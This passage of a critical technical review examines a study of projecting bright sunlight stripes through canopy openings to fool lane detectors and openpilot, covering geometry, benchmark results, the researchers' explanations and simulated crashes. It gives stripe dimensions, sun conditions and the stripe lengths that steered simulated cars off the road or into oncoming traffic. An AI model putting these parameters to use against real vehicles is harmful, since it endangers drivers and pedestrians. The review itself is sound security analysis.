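The distance *d* is measured along the slanting ray, so it equals *h*/sin(*ALT*) and grows quickly when the sun is low. The table gives the results of the calculation for a 12 cm opening in the field trial and in the group's two examples. For the field trial, the assumed height is 2.95 m and the assumed sun altitude is 27°.

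| Case | Distance travelled by the light | Width of each blurred edge | Direct sunlight at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field trial | 6.5 m | 6 cm | 100% |
| 10 m height, sun at 45° | 14 m | 13 cm | about 97% |
| 10 m height, sun at 10° | 58 m | 53 cm | about 28% |

The second row shows that losing the core makes little difference at first. The low-sun case is much worse for an attacker, because light from the 12 cm opening spreads over a band about 65 cm wide, and even the brightest part receives less than a third of the direct sunlight. The shadow reaches 62 m in this example, but at that distance the stripe would look more like a faint blur than a painted line.

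The field-trial figures are consistent with moderate blur. A 12 cm opening should have produced a stripe with a fully lit core 6 cm wide and a total width of 18 cm, including the faded edges. The reported width of about 13.7 cm falls between the two. The measurement depends on where someone places the edge of the blurred stripe.

The search on the three detectors did not include blur. The program raised the lightness by the same amount throughout the stripe and left the road outside unchanged, so every stripe had perfectly sharp edges on the road surface. The search's success rates therefore don't measure how much blur a detector tolerates.

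The miniature road provides some evidence that a blurred stripe can still pass for a lane line. Its openings were 0.31 cm wide and its stripes about 2.2 cm. If the lamp enlarged the width by the same factor as the length, the stripes would have been about 0.5 cm wide without blur. The rest of the width probably came from the size of the lamp, which blurs edges as the sun's disc does. openpilot still accepted the stripes as lane lines, although the test used an indoor model lit by a lamp.

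### Drift

A stripe moves as the sun does. As the sun climbs, the shadow of a fixed point moves back towards the occluder at a speed of

*h* × *r* / sin²(*ALT*)

where *r* is the rate at which the sun's altitude changes, in radians. Take a height of 10 m, a sun altitude of 45° and a climb of 12° an hour, which is typical of a summer morning in the southern United States. The result is 10 × 0.209 / 0.5, or 4.2 m an hour, which is about 7 cm a minute. A 12 cm stripe moves by its own width in less than two minutes.

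The stripe moves slightly more slowly as the sun rises. Over the full hour, as the sun's altitude increases from 45° to 57°, the stripe moves 3.5 m. On a north–south road with the sun in the east, it moves across the road by almost the width of a typical US lane.

The stripe drifts much faster when the sun is low. At an altitude of 10°, the same climb would move it more than a metre a minute. The sun's bearing also changes, which moves the stripe at right angles to that drift. Around noon the sun hardly climbs, but its bearing changes quickly, so the stripe keeps moving. If the opening is level, the stripe's orientation stays constant, because parallel light projects the opening without rotating it.

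A stripe may still cause a false detection after some drift. In 2024 the group placed a 25 m stripe at several distances from a real marking, from 10 cm to 4 m, and all three detectors detected it as a lane line each time. However, a stripe that has moved a metre marks a different false lane, which may no longer lead a car where the attacker intended. The four shape and position measurements in the search describe a stripe at a single moment, so they don't show how long a fixed canopy would work.

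The group's movable holder, which was an automated mount in the 2024 version, could in principle adjust for the sun's movement, but the group reports no test of it over time.

A shadow is blurrier and drifts faster when the object casting it is higher. At the same sun altitude, raising a canopy from 5 m to 10 m doubles how far its shadow shifts from the spot below it, but also doubles the blur and the speed of the drift.

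### How often the sun is suitable

The 2026 version analyzes how often sunlight would permit the attack. The researchers took solar measurements at five-minute intervals from 2021 to 2025 for Phoenix, Las Vegas, Albuquerque, Seattle and Pittsburgh. They considered mounting heights of 5 m and 10 m and varied the orientation of the road and canopy in steps of 15°.

The researchers counted an interval as available if *SL* was at least 25 m and the direct normal irradiance was at least 400 W/m². Direct normal irradiance is the power per square meter of direct sunlight on a surface facing the sun. The researchers included every daylight interval, so cloudy ones counted as unavailable if their irradiance was below 400 W/m².

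| Mounting height | Annual medians | Seasonal medians |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2.22–4.14% | 1.53–5.37% |
| 10 m | 9.38–17.25% | 7.41–19.45% |

Each figure is a median across the orientations, so a particular plot could have more or less suitable time. Daylight averages about 12 hours a day over a year, so the annual figures amount to 16 to 30 minutes a day at 5 m, and 68 minutes to just over two hours at 10 m. There are long gaps within these averages, since a cloudy week might have no suitable time.

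Even these modest figures depend on a generous criterion. *SL* measures the reach of the shadow, so an interval can count as available when the stripe is far shorter than 25 m. There is also no upper limit, so a shadow can count even if it crosses the road and ends on the other side.

The criterion is easier to meet when the sun is low, which is also when blur is worst. The researchers don't state the canopy length they used for this analysis. The 5 m canopy in their earlier example would cast a shadow reaching 25 m only with the sun below about 27° at a mounting height of 10 m, or below about 14° at 5 m. In both cases the light travels more than 20 m to the far end of the shadow. The centre of a stripe cast there by a 12 cm opening would receive at most about three-quarters of the direct sunlight, so no part of the stripe would be fully lit. A much longer canopy could meet the criterion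 with a higher sun and a shorter light path.

The irradiance threshold also overstates the light on the road, because low sunlight spreads over a larger area of level ground. With the sun at 10°, direct sunlight of 400 W/m² delivers only about 69 W/m² to the road. If we assume, for illustration, that the sky adds 60 W/m² to both sunlit and shaded asphalt, the sunlit road receives just over twice as much light as the shaded road. This is well below the fivefold difference in the Retinex example, and blur weakens the stripe further.

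A stripe of sunlight can drift enough to matter within a single five-minute interval. With the sun at 27° and climbing 12° an hour, a stripe cast from a height of 10 m moves more than 80 cm in that time. The researchers counted each interval separately and didn't test whether a fixed canopy would keep its stripes in a useful position from one interval to the next. They also left out trees and neighbouring buildings, and they say the percentages don't estimate how often an attack would succeed.

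However, the criterion can be too strict. It would have excluded the field trial conditions in which the Civic followed the stripes, because the calculated reach there was only 18.26 m.

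## Why lane detectors accept the bright stripe

Lane detectors also make mistakes on shadows that nobody designed. Fences and lamp posts cast long, thin shadows that resemble lane lines, and a railing can leave bright lines of sunlight between the shadows of its bars. Benchmarks of these natural cases show roughly how large the errors are. The group at Clemson has proposed that the errors on the negative shadow come from a step that removes shadows from the image before the detector looks for lines.

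### Errors caused by ordinary shadows

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured in *LanEvil* how "environmental illusions", natural features of a scene that look like lane markings or hide them, affect lane detectors. They built 94 scenes in the CARLA simulator, covering 14 kinds of illusion in four groups: road damage, traffic that blocks the view, shadows and reflections. For each kind, they recorded driving images with and without the illusion. The five detectors they tested lost an average of 5.37 percentage points of accuracy. Shadows caused the largest average loss, 7.39 points.

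*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expands this benchmark into LanEvil++. The new version has the same number of scenes and lane detection images, but adds two detectors, LaneFormer and CLRNet, and a set of driving models that answer questions in words. The average loss is now 5.27 points, and the loss from shadows is 7.20. The results for the original five detectors are unchanged, so the smaller averages come entirely from the two added detectors and don't show that lane detectors have improved.

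All seven detectors performed worse in the shadow scenes:

| Detector | Accuracy without shadow (%) | Accuracy with shadow (%) | F1 without shadow (%) | F1 with shadow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 86.07 | 79.48 | 60.35 | 48.23 |
| UFLD | 74.01 | 67.73 | 36.32 | 26.18 |
| BezierLaneNet | 78.32 | 68.79 | 50.93 | 41.41 |
| GANet | 93.02 | 83.44 | 89.33 | 73.50 |
| SCNN | 70.33 | 65.38 | 49.42 | 34.92 |
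| LaneFormer | 93.41 | 86.20 | 90.24 | 76.44 |
| CLRNet | 91.22 | 84.95 | 88.02 | 74.35 |

CLRNet is the most relevant of these to the negative shadow study, because the designers of CLRerNet built their detector on it.

Accuracy in this benchmark is the share of points on the real lane lines that the detector places within 20 pixels of their true position. Adding a false line doesn't lower accuracy, so the headline figures don't reflect the error that a negative shadow depends on.

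The F1 score does count false lines. It combines precision, the share of marked lines that are correct, with recall, the share of real lines that the detector finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a road has two lines, and a detector marks both but also marks a stripe of sunlight as a line. Its accuracy is 100%, but its precision is 2/3 and its F1 score is 0.8.

Averaged across the published results for the seven detectors, the F1 score fell by 12.8 points for shadows and 13.4 for reflections, so shadows are not the worst illusion by this measure. These losses don't show how many false lines the detectors marked. A line counts as correct only if more than 85% of its points are correct, so the score also falls when a detector finds a real line but misplaces part of it.

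Two of the four kinds of shadow in the benchmark resemble a negative shadow. In the "Rail" scenes, light passes through the gaps in a railing and forms bright lines on the road. In the "Wire" scenes, a detector may mistake either the dark shadows of power lines or the bright gaps between them for markings. Zhang and colleagues describe the bright lines as similar to lane markings in shape and colour. Their main results combine these scenes with the dark shadows of fences and streetlights, so the 7.20-point loss doesn't measure the effect of bright stripes alone.

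Detectors lose more accuracy as the illusion becomes more severe. Across all illusions, accuracy fell by 2.51 points at the mildest of five levels and by 19.07 at the most severe. In a small test with 100 images per combination, GANet lost an average of 8.9 points when two kinds of illusion appeared together, compared with 7.5 for one kind. The worst pair, shadow and traffic, reduced accuracy by 9.4 points.

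The detectors were trained on 40,000 simulated images without any of the designed illusions, so part of the loss may come from unfamiliarity, and training on many such shadows might help. The simulated roads also differ from real ones. When the researchers trained LaneATT on three sets of real road images, its F1 scores were 77% to 97% on real test images from the same sets but only 48% to 58% on the LanEvil++ test images. The illusions account for some of this difference, but probably not all.

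The effect also appears in photographs of real roads. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues collected 1,400 images with illusions from a camera on a car and compared them with normal frames. A LaneATT detector trained on real motorway images lost 13.55 points of accuracy on the shadow images, about twice LaneATT's loss in the simulator. This test covered only one detector, and the photographs isolated the shadow less precisely than the simulated scenes did because the two sets of frames could differ in other ways.

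Shadows had a much smaller effect on the four models that answer questions about driving scenes. Their average score fell by only 0.56 points, the smallest loss of the four groups. But Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT to grade how well the models' answers matched the expected ones, and a model can describe a scene correctly without being able to locate the edge of the lane.

### The intensity-bias explanation

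The benchmarks show that shadows cause errors, but not why. The Clemson group's explanation concerns software that removes shadows from an image. Many such programs brighten the image using a mask, which marks the pixels that are in shade. In some, a neural network produces both the mask and the corrected image.

The group takes the term "intensity bias" from *Mitigating Intensity Bias in Shadow Detection via Feature Decomposition and Reweighting*, a 2021 conference paper by Zhu, Xu and colleagues. A shadow detector with this bias tends to classify bright patches inside a shadow as unshaded and may classify dark surfaces as shadow.

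*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* argues that lane detectors share a weakness because they remove shadows before looking for markings. Shadow removal helps a detector find markings that shade has obscured. It should also suppress dark, line-shaped shadows, so the researchers chose a bright stripe for their attack. They argue that the software doesn't remove the stripe because it is bright, and that the lane detector then mistakes it for paint.

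A negative shadow is a strip of road in full sun, so shadow-removal software is correct to classify it as unshaded. The software should then brighten the shaded road on either side, which would remove the contrast between the stripe and the road.

The Retinex example, in which shade cuts the light to a fifth, makes this concrete. Shaded asphalt has a brightness of 0.1, the sunlit stripe 0.5 and sunlit white paint 2.5. The result of shadow removal depends on which areas the software multiplies by five:

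| Area that the software brightens | Road around the stripe | Stripe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Only the shaded road | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The shaded road and the stripe | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Intensity bias would produce the result in the middle row, where the stripe vanishes. The bottom row is the worst for the driver because the stripe becomes as bright as white paint in the sun. This happens only if the software does the opposite of intensity bias, ignoring the stripe's brightness and treating the whole outline of the canopy's shadow as shade.

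Real shadow-removal software is less precise. If it brightened the shaded road only to 0.3, the attack would be weaker, but the stripe would still be about 1.7 times as bright as its surroundings and might still be detected as a lane line.

The researchers also count histogram equalisation as a shadow-removal technique. It spreads the brightness values in an image over a wider range without locating the shadows. This could increase the contrast between a dark road and a bright stripe, so a detector that used it might be easier to fool. The researchers didn't test this, and the increase in contrast wouldn't come from misclassifying the stripe as unshaded.

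They write that the weakness persists despite "feature decomposition" and "reweighting schemes", the two methods in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper. For these methods, they cite a paper on feature decomposition in general machine learning and another on correcting survey data for coverage error. Judging by their titles, neither is about shadows.

### Shadow removal in the three detectors

The explanation also requires the tested detectors to have a shadow-removal step. The group has not shown that CLRerNet, HybridNets or TwinLiteNet has one.

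*Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection*, the 2024 version, claims that advanced detectors use techniques such as colour-space conversion and histogram equalisation to cope with difficult lighting, citing the papers on CLRerNet and TwinLiteNet, among others. The 2026 version makes a similar claim but cites only the paper on CondLaneNet, a detector the researchers didn't test. Neither version identifies the part of any tested detector that removes shadows.

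The shadow-removal programs the group describes, such as ST-CGAN and ShadowFormer, are general tools for restoring photographs, and the researchers don't name a lane detector that uses them. They cite a 2017 lane detection method by Hoang and colleagues that was designed to withstand shadows. That method shows that some developers deal with shadows explicitly, but it doesn't support the 2024 claim that removing them is a universal step.

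Developers of neural lane detectors usually only crop an image, resize it and rescale its pixel values before it enters the network. A network may learn during training to find lines in both sun and shade, but this ability is spread through its layers and isn't a separate step that someone could switch off or inspect for bias. The group would need to trace an image through each detector's code to establish whether any of the three is an exception, and it doesn't report doing so.

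The group's main tests on still images provide evidence against the explanation. The program brightened only the stripe, so a shadow-removal step would have had no canopy shadow to remove, but all three detectors still accepted many of the stripes.

### The genetic search

The group's search program is a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on natural selection. It begins with random stripes, each defined by its width, length, angle and distance from a real marking. It draws each stripe on a bird's-eye view of the road, converts the image to the driver's view and runs the detectors on it. After scoring all the stripes, it keeps the higher-scoring half and creates new stripes by combining the measurements of those it kept and changing some at random. The program repeats this for a set number of rounds and returns the stripe with the highest score.

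The score has two equally weighted parts:

score = 0.5 × average overlap + 0.5 × share of detectors fooled

The overlap is the fraction of the stripe's pixels that a detector marks as a lane line. Suppose TwinLiteNet marks 80% of a stripe, HybridNets marks 70% and CLRerNet marks none of it. The average overlap is 0.5 and two of the three detectors are fooled, so the score is about 0.58. If all three had marked 40% of the stripe, and this were enough to count as fooling them, the score would be 0.70. Stripes that fool every detector therefore tend to score higher, even if each detector marks only part of the stripe.

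The researchers don't state how much overlap counts as fooling a detector, how many stripes are in each round, or how many rounds there are. Readers therefore can't repeat the search exactly from the paper alone, but the researchers link to their code.

All three detectors consistently accepted stripes with roughly the proportions of a lane line. These stripes were more than 10 m long, about 6 to 36 cm wide and angled less than 15° from the real marking. CLRerNet and TwinLiteNet accepted them at a wide range of distances from the marking. HybridNets mostly accepted stripes close to the centre line or the kerb.

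These ranges show where the search found successful stripes, but they don't show how likely a stripe within them is to succeed. A genetic algorithm mostly tries stripes similar to those that have already scored well, so it tests other kinds less thoroughly. The published procedure also takes a single road image as input, and the researchers don't report how much the ranges change with a different road surface, camera position or set of real markings.

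Shape also matters, which is another reason to doubt that brightness alone explains the error. Shadow-removal software with an intensity bias should treat a short or very wide patch of sunlight the same as an equally bright stripe that fools a lane detector, but the detectors respond to bright areas that are also long, narrow and roughly aligned with the road.

The researchers then tested how much the stripe's brightness matters. They started with a stripe that fooled all three detectors, varied one measurement at a time and repeated each test at six levels of contrast. Each result is based on about 100 similar stripes. At low contrast, shorter stripes worked less well and the narrowest ones often failed, while longer and wider stripes still worked in most conditions. Distance and angle made less difference, but the researchers varied both only within a small range.

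These results appear as colours, not as exact rates. Green means at least 70% of the stripes succeeded, red means 30% or less, and yellow covers everything in between. With 100 trials, a true success rate of 70% can easily produce a measured rate from 61% to 79%, so a green cell and a yellow one may not differ much.

The failures at low contrast matter for the outdoor attack, where a low sun weakens the stripe.

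### Earlier tests with a simulated canopy

In an exploratory test for the 2024 version, the researchers placed an object with an opening above a road in the CARLA simulator, which rendered both the shadow and the bright stripe. These images resemble the real attack more closely than those in the genetic search because the stripe lies inside a shadow.

All three detectors rejected stripes 1 or 2 m long and generally accepted more stripes as the length increased. They also rejected any stripe more than three times as wide as the real markings. The 2026 search found the same bias toward line-like shapes when there was no surrounding shadow.

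The detectors differed in which stripe angles they accepted. CLRerNet and HybridNets accepted stripes up to about 9° from the real marking, but did so less reliably above 11.5°. TwinLiteNet accepted a stripe at every angle tested, including 53°, where the stripe would cut across the lane. One possible reason is that TwinLiteNet labels individual pixels, so it can mark a bright band without checking whether the whole line makes sense as part of a road. But HybridNets also labels pixels and was more selective, so the type of network can't fully explain the difference.

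The published results of this test contain two inconsistencies. The researchers write that CLRerNet consistently accepted longer stripes at all distances, but their table shows that it rejected stripes of every length half a metre from the real marking. The table also shows that HybridNets accepted a 20 m stripe of normal width one metre from the marking in the length test, but rejected one with the same measurements in the width test. The stripes may have differed in some unreported way, or the detector may have been close to its threshold. In either case, a single tick or cross in the table is weak evidence of a detector's limits.

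### The change in stripe width

The two versions of the study also give different widths for successful stripes. In the 2024 version, the averages were 1.16 m for CLRerNet, 1.24 m for HybridNets and 1.20 m for TwinLiteNet. In the 2026 version, the effective range was 6 to 36 cm. The 2024 averages are more than three times the upper limit of this range, and a stripe that wide looks little like a painted line.

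The 2024 averages came from a test in which the researchers drew 7,979 stripes on each of four road images. They varied the width from 10 cm to 4 m in steps of 20 cm, so only two widths, 10 and 30 cm, fall within the 2026 range. With so many wide stripes, even a moderate number of successes among them would raise the average.

The unsuccessful stripes had similar average widths: 1.43 m for CLRerNet, 1.30 m for HybridNets and 1.62 m for TwinLiteNet. For HybridNets, the average widths of successful and unsuccessful stripes differed by only 6 cm, although widths within each group typically varied by about a metre. The averages therefore reflect the choice of test stripes more than any width that the detectors were more likely to accept.

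The researchers also changed how they measured success between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, they counted an attack as successful if adding the stripe made the detector mark enough new lane pixels. Marking one edge of a broad bright patch could be enough. In 2026, the score depended partly on how much of the stripe the detector's output covered. This puts wide stripes at a disadvantage, because a 16 cm line drawn along a stripe 1.2 m wide covers only about 13% of it.

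This difference may also explain why the 2024 results conflict with each other. In the exploratory test, stripes more than three times as wide as the markings always failed. If the markings were about 16 cm wide, the figure the group uses elsewhere, the limit would be about half a metre. But the average successful stripe in the systematic test was more than twice that width.

The average length of successful stripes in 2024, about 6.5 m, is unreliable for a similar reason. The researchers removed any stripe that extended beyond the 4 m lane. A 25 m stripe at an angle of 10° would have been removed because it spans 4.3 m from side to side. Long stripes could therefore remain in the test only if they were nearly parallel to the marking, while short ones could be at almost any angle. The published formula for this rule has its sine and cosine swapped. Applied literally, it would have removed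 every parallel stripe longer than 4 m, so the researchers presumably used the correct form in their program.

The 2026 range is the better guide because it agrees with the exploratory test and with the shape of real markings.

### The mechanism test

The 2026 version includes an experiment to test whether contrast causes the false detections. It starts from the 2,000 high-contrast stripes, and each detector accepted 11% to 20% of these.

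For each stripe the detector accepted, the researchers reduced the contrast inside it using a smoothed version of the local lighting. They kept the stripe's shape and position, the pixels outside it and the detector's settings the same, then reran the detector to see whether the false line disappeared.

The control was the same adjustment to a different patch of road of similar size. This allowed the researchers to check whether the false line disappeared simply because someone had edited the image. The counts of removed lines in the table follow from the percentages they published:

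| Detector | Accepted stripes | False lines removed by reducing the stripe's contrast | False lines removed by the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwinLiteNet | 403 | 400 (99.3%) | 73 (18.1%) |
| HybridNets | 211 | 209 (99.1%) | 9 (4.3%) |
| CLRerNet | 263 | 222 (84.4%) | 4 (1.5%) |

The researchers compared the two adjustments with an exact McNemar test, which is for paired yes-or-no results and uses only the cases where the two outcomes differ. The probability of a difference this large by chance was below 1 in 10,000.

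The experiment is strong evidence that the detectors need contrast between the stripe and the road. When the contrast was removed, nearly all the false lines disappeared from the output of TwinLiteNet and HybridNets, even though the stripe's location and outline hadn't changed. This rules out an unrelated cause for the false lines, such as a nearby kerb.

CLRerNet is a partial exception, since it still marked 41 of its 263 stripes. The adjustment may have left enough contrast for it to detect them. Or some stripes may have been so close to a real marking or kerb that they overlapped a line CLRerNet would have drawn anyway. Comparing the 41 cases with the original images, without the stripes, could distinguish between these explanations.

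In the control test, a change to an unrelated patch of road removed 73 of TwinLiteNet's false lines, or nearly one in five. These detections seem to have been fragile, so a small difference between camera frames might have removed them too. This could matter in a moving car, where the image changes constantly.

The control is fairly weak. A plain patch of asphalt has little contrast, so smoothing its lighting changes the image much less than smoothing a bright stripe does. The control shows that minor editing elsewhere usually has no effect, but not whether an equally large change, such as removing another bright object, would have one.

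A bigger limitation is that the test can't distinguish the group's explanation from ordinary lane detection. Any software that looks for differences in brightness will have trouble detecting a stripe with reduced contrast. A detector would probably also miss a real painted line after the same treatment, and that wouldn't be evidence of a fault in shadow removal. The researchers acknowledge part of this problem, describing the results as consistent with intensity bias but adding that they "do not isolate a specific shadow-removal implementation".

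A more informative experiment would use two images of the same road with equal contrast between the stripe and the asphalt next to it. The stripe would lie inside a large shadow in one image and on an evenly lit road in the other. If detectors accepted it equally often in both, the shadow would matter only as a source of contrast. The group could also run a detector with and without a known shadow-removal program and count the false lines each time. Accurate shadow removal should reduce the count, according to the Retinex calculation.

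Until someone runs these tests, the simplest explanation is that the detectors have learned to mark long, bright bands that follow the road. In most training images such a band is paint, so a network can score well without learning to tell paint from sunlight. Zhang and colleagues list BDD100K, the collection of driving images used to train HybridNets and TwinLiteNet, as not covering misleading shadows. The collection must contain many ordinary shadows, but sunlit stripes shaped like lane lines are probably rare. The LanEvil team also improved its detectors' accuracy by adding misleading image areas to their training, which suggests that limited training contributes to the problem.

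How to fix the error depends on its cause. A carmaker could repair or replace a faulty shadow-removal step without changing the detector. But if the detector itself has learned to accept any bright band of the right shape, the carmaker would have to retrain it on such stripes or give the system other information, such as a map or the shape of the shadow around the stripe.

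## From a false line to a wrong path

A car's software can mark a stripe of sunlight as a lane line and still keep the car on course. In the group's simulated drives, openpilot did this whenever there was only one stripe, in all three scenarios: the missed left turn, the drift into an oncoming car and the departure to the right that ends at a bus stop. The attack succeeded only with two parallel stripes, which together looked like a lane.

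### Why one stripe was not enough

Simple geometry explains much of how a false line shifts a car's path. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide drives along the centre of a 3.6 m lane, with 0.9 m to spare on each side. A stripe appears inside the lane, 1 m from the left line, and the software mistakes it for the left boundary. The remaining space is 2.6 m wide, so a planner that follows the midline moves the car 0.5 m to the right. The car is still inside the lane, but its right side is now only 0.4 m from the real right-hand line.

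The same holds for any single stripe inside the lane. As long as the software keeps one real boundary and centres the car in a space wider than the car, the car can't cross that boundary. Two false lines remove this protection because neither edge of the space is a real lane boundary.

*Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection* describes how the single stripe failed in each scenario:

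- At the left turn, openpilot treated the space between the stripe and the kerb as the road ahead. The kerb then curved to the left, the space widened in that direction, and the car followed the kerb round the corner.
- On the two-way road, the car first drove between the stripe and the real marking. After it passed the stripe, it used the kerb again and never entered the oncoming lane.
- Near the bus stop, the car drove between the stripe and the kerb, and went back to the real marking and the kerb once the stripe was behind it.

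With two stripes, the car switched to the false lane in stages. On the two-way road, it first drove between the right-hand stripe and the real marking, then ignored the real marking as it neared the left-hand stripe, and ended up between the two stripes. In the bus stop scenario, the car also went through an intermediate stage, where it used one stripe and the kerb. At the left turn, according to *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, the car began the turn correctly with the kerb as its guide, then abandoned the turn and went straight off the road.

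The researchers don't report how many single-stripe layouts they tried, so the result doesn't prove that one stripe can never work. For instance, a stripe in the neighbouring lane could make the lane appear wider and shift its midline across the real centre line, if the software ignored the paint in between.

### What openpilot 0.9.5 steered by

The midline explanation assumes that the software steers by the lane lines it detects. The version of openpilot in the study did not.

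Comma.ai wrote in its release post *openpilot 0.9.0* that it had already introduced end-to-end lateral planning, first as an option and later as the default. Lateral planning is the choice of where the car goes from side to side. This change removed lane-line positions from the steering logic and left the choice of path to a neural network trained on human driving.

Version 0.9.5 came after that change but before 0.9.6. In *openpilot 0.9.7*, comma.ai wrote that 0.9.6 made lateral planning "completely end-to-end", because the network began to output the desired curvature of the car's path directly. In 0.9.5, the network still predicted a path, and a separate program with some hand-written rules turned it into a smooth course the car could follow. The same network produced the lane lines on the screen, but openpilot did not use them to steer.

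The simulator crashes are still valid results, since the stripes were in the camera images and the car left its lane. But the group's explanation needs to change. They say openpilot misreads the stripes as lane lines, works out the "drivable space" between them and drives there. In version 0.9.5, one network produced both the false lines and the wrong path, and the lines didn't cause the path. Human drivers nearly always stay between painted lines, so a network trained on their driving could plausibly learn to predict a path between two bright bands that look like paint.

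This offers another explanation for why a single stripe failed. With one stripe, the kerb and at least one real marking still suggest the usual path. Two parallel stripes look like a complete lane, and the network may have given that more weight than the real markings. Both explanations predict the same crashes. The researchers could compare them by recording the predicted path in every frame alongside the detected lines, but they report only the lines, the drivable space and the outcome of each drive.

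More importantly, the study includes no closed-loop test of a system that steers by detected lane lines, which is the kind of system its title and threat model describe. CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet detected the stripes as lane lines but didn't steer a car, and openpilot steered one without using its lane lines, so the detection and steering results aren't connected in the way the group suggests. A system that steers by detected lines might be easier to mislead because it has less other information to use, or harder if its tracker rejects sudden jumps.

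End-to-end driving models can still follow false markings, even though they aren't tied to lane lines. In the simulator, one such network ignored a single false stripe but followed a pair.

Comma.ai has changed the software considerably since then. Version 0.9.7 feeds the network's previous curvature prediction back into it, which the company credits with smoother steering. This could dampen a brief error or prolong one that has already begun. In *openpilot 0.10*, comma.ai introduced a training method in which a world model (a network that has learned to predict how a driving scene continues) supervises the driving model. These later versions also steer without lane lines. The group reports results only for 0.9.5, so the study doesn't show whether the current software would follow the same stripes.

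### How far a stripe can lead a car

If a car follows a straight line of length *L* at an angle *β* to the road, it moves sideways by

*L* sin *β*

The group reports that the stripes in its field trial were about 18.5 m long and set at an angle of about 6°, which gives a shift of 18.5 × 0.105, or 1.9 m. The table gives the shift for other lengths and angles. The first column uses 12.5 m, the length of the field-trial canopy, because a level canopy can't cast a stripe longer than itself.

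| Angle to the road | 12.5 m | 18.5 m | 25 m | 35 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.9 m | 1.2 m |
| 6° | 1.3 m | 1.9 m | 2.6 m | 3.7 m |
| 10° | 2.2 m | 3.2 m | 4.3 m | 6.1 m |

A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3.6 m lane, begins to cross the line after shifting 0.9 m sideways and has left the lane completely after 2.7 m. A shift of 1.9 m would put more than half of the car over the line.

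These figures assume that the car follows the stripe exactly from end to end, but a real car needs some distance to turn onto it. The stripe also changes the car's heading. If the car still points 6° away from the road when the stripe ends, it drifts another 10 cm sideways for every metre it drives, until the software finds the real lane again. A short stripe can therefore have a larger effect than its length suggests if no clear marking follows it.

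If the steering produces a steady sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², a firm but ordinary manoeuvre, the car needs 0.95 seconds to move 0.9 m sideways. In that time it travels about 4 m along the road at 10 mph, 15 m at 35 mph and 25 m at 60 mph. By this estimate, a faster car needs a longer stripe, though the software can detect the stripe in advance and may begin to turn before the car reaches it.

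### The simulated drives

The group ran openpilot in the CARLA simulator at 10, 15, 20, 35 and 60 mph. These closed-loop tests are the study's best evidence that the stripes can change where a car goes.

In 2024 the group tested pairs of stripes from 10 to 70 m long, in steps of 10 m. The table shows the shortest pair that succeeded at each speed. Every longer pair also succeeded.

| Speed | Missed left turn | Collision with oncoming car | Departure towards bus stop |
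|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 20 m | 40 m | none |
| 15 mph | 20 m | 30 m | 70 m |
| 20 mph | 20 m | 30 m | 60 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 30 m | 50 m |
| 60 mph | 20 m | 60 m | 50 m |

Length mattered in all three scenarios. Stripes 10 m long never worked, and the share of combinations of scenario and speed in which the attack succeeded rose from a third at 20 m to 14 of 15 (93.33%) at 70 m. The group reports one success or failure for each combination and doesn't state how many times it ran each one, so 93.33% isn't the chance that a given attempt succeeds.

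The effect of speed is less clear. The group writes that faster cars generally need longer stripes, and this fits the collision scenario, where the required length doubled between 35 and 60 mph. The bus stop scenario shows the opposite. No pair worked at 10 mph, even though the car would take almost 16 seconds to pass a 70 m stripe, while 50 m was enough at 35 and 60 mph. The group doesn't explain this, but one possible reason is that a slow car gives the software many more camera frames per metre in which to find the real lane again.

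Scenario names can also mislead. In the abstract of the 2024 version, the group claimed that a 20 m stripe could direct a vehicle off the road with a 100% violation rate at speeds over 10 mph. That result is for the missed left turn. In the scenario that the group now calls "off-road deviation", 20 m stripes failed at every speed. In the conclusion, the group made the broader claim that such an attack could steer "any AV" off the road, although it had tested only one driving system.

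In the left-turn scenario, the attack failed at 10 m even at 60 mph, presumably because the car made the turn. A car can't turn at an ordinary intersection at that speed. Even with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², which is hard cornering, a turn at 60 mph needs a radius of about 180 m. Either the road was closer to a wide bend or the car slowed down first. Since version 0.9.0, openpilot has had an optional experimental mode that slows for turns, but the group doesn't mention whether it was on. If the car did slow down, the speeds given for this scenario aren't the speeds at which it left the road.

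### The change from 70 m to 35 m

The 2026 version also reports an average success rate of 93.33%, but for stripes 35 m long. It covers lengths of 25, 30 and 35 m at the same five speeds and no longer includes the 70 m stripes.

These results conflict with the earlier ones. In 2024 the average success rate was 53% at 30 m and 60% at 40 m, so a 35 m pair should have succeeded in somewhat more than half of the settings. In 2026 it succeeded in every setting except the departure towards the bus stop at 10 mph.

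The two sets look much more alike if the 2024 lengths are halved. The only test that failed at 35 m in 2026 is also the only one that failed at 70 m in 2024. At 60 mph, 25 m stripes succeeded at the left turn and the bus stop in 2026 but failed to cause a head-on collision, and 50 m stripes had the same results in 2024. In both versions, the group writes that the danger near the bus stop increases at "35 and 65 mph", with lengths of 50 to 70 m in the first and 25 to 35 m in the second. Neither version includes a test at 65 mph.

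The 2026 version still places the higher risk of a head-on collision beyond 30 m, but its own results show successful collisions at 25 m at every speed except 60 mph. The 30 m claim seems to be left over from the older results.

The group doesn't explain the change. It may have found that the simulated stripes were half as long as it had thought and corrected the labels. Or it may have run new tests with a different set-up that happened to produce a similar pattern. The difference matters to an attacker because even a 25 m stripe requires a very long canopy, and a 50 m one is hardly plausible. The 2026 lengths are the group's current claim, but readers can't tell from the text whether they rest on new drives, so the earlier figures can't be counted as independent support.

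In the simulations, longer pairs of stripes misled openpilot in more settings than shorter ones, and some pairs caused crashes in all three scenarios. The trend with length is more certain than the exact length needed, which is uncertain by a factor of two.

### The miniature road

The group next built a model road and mounted a Comma 3X above it to test the head-on scenario with real light and a real camera. A lamp cast the two stripes, each about 64 cm long.

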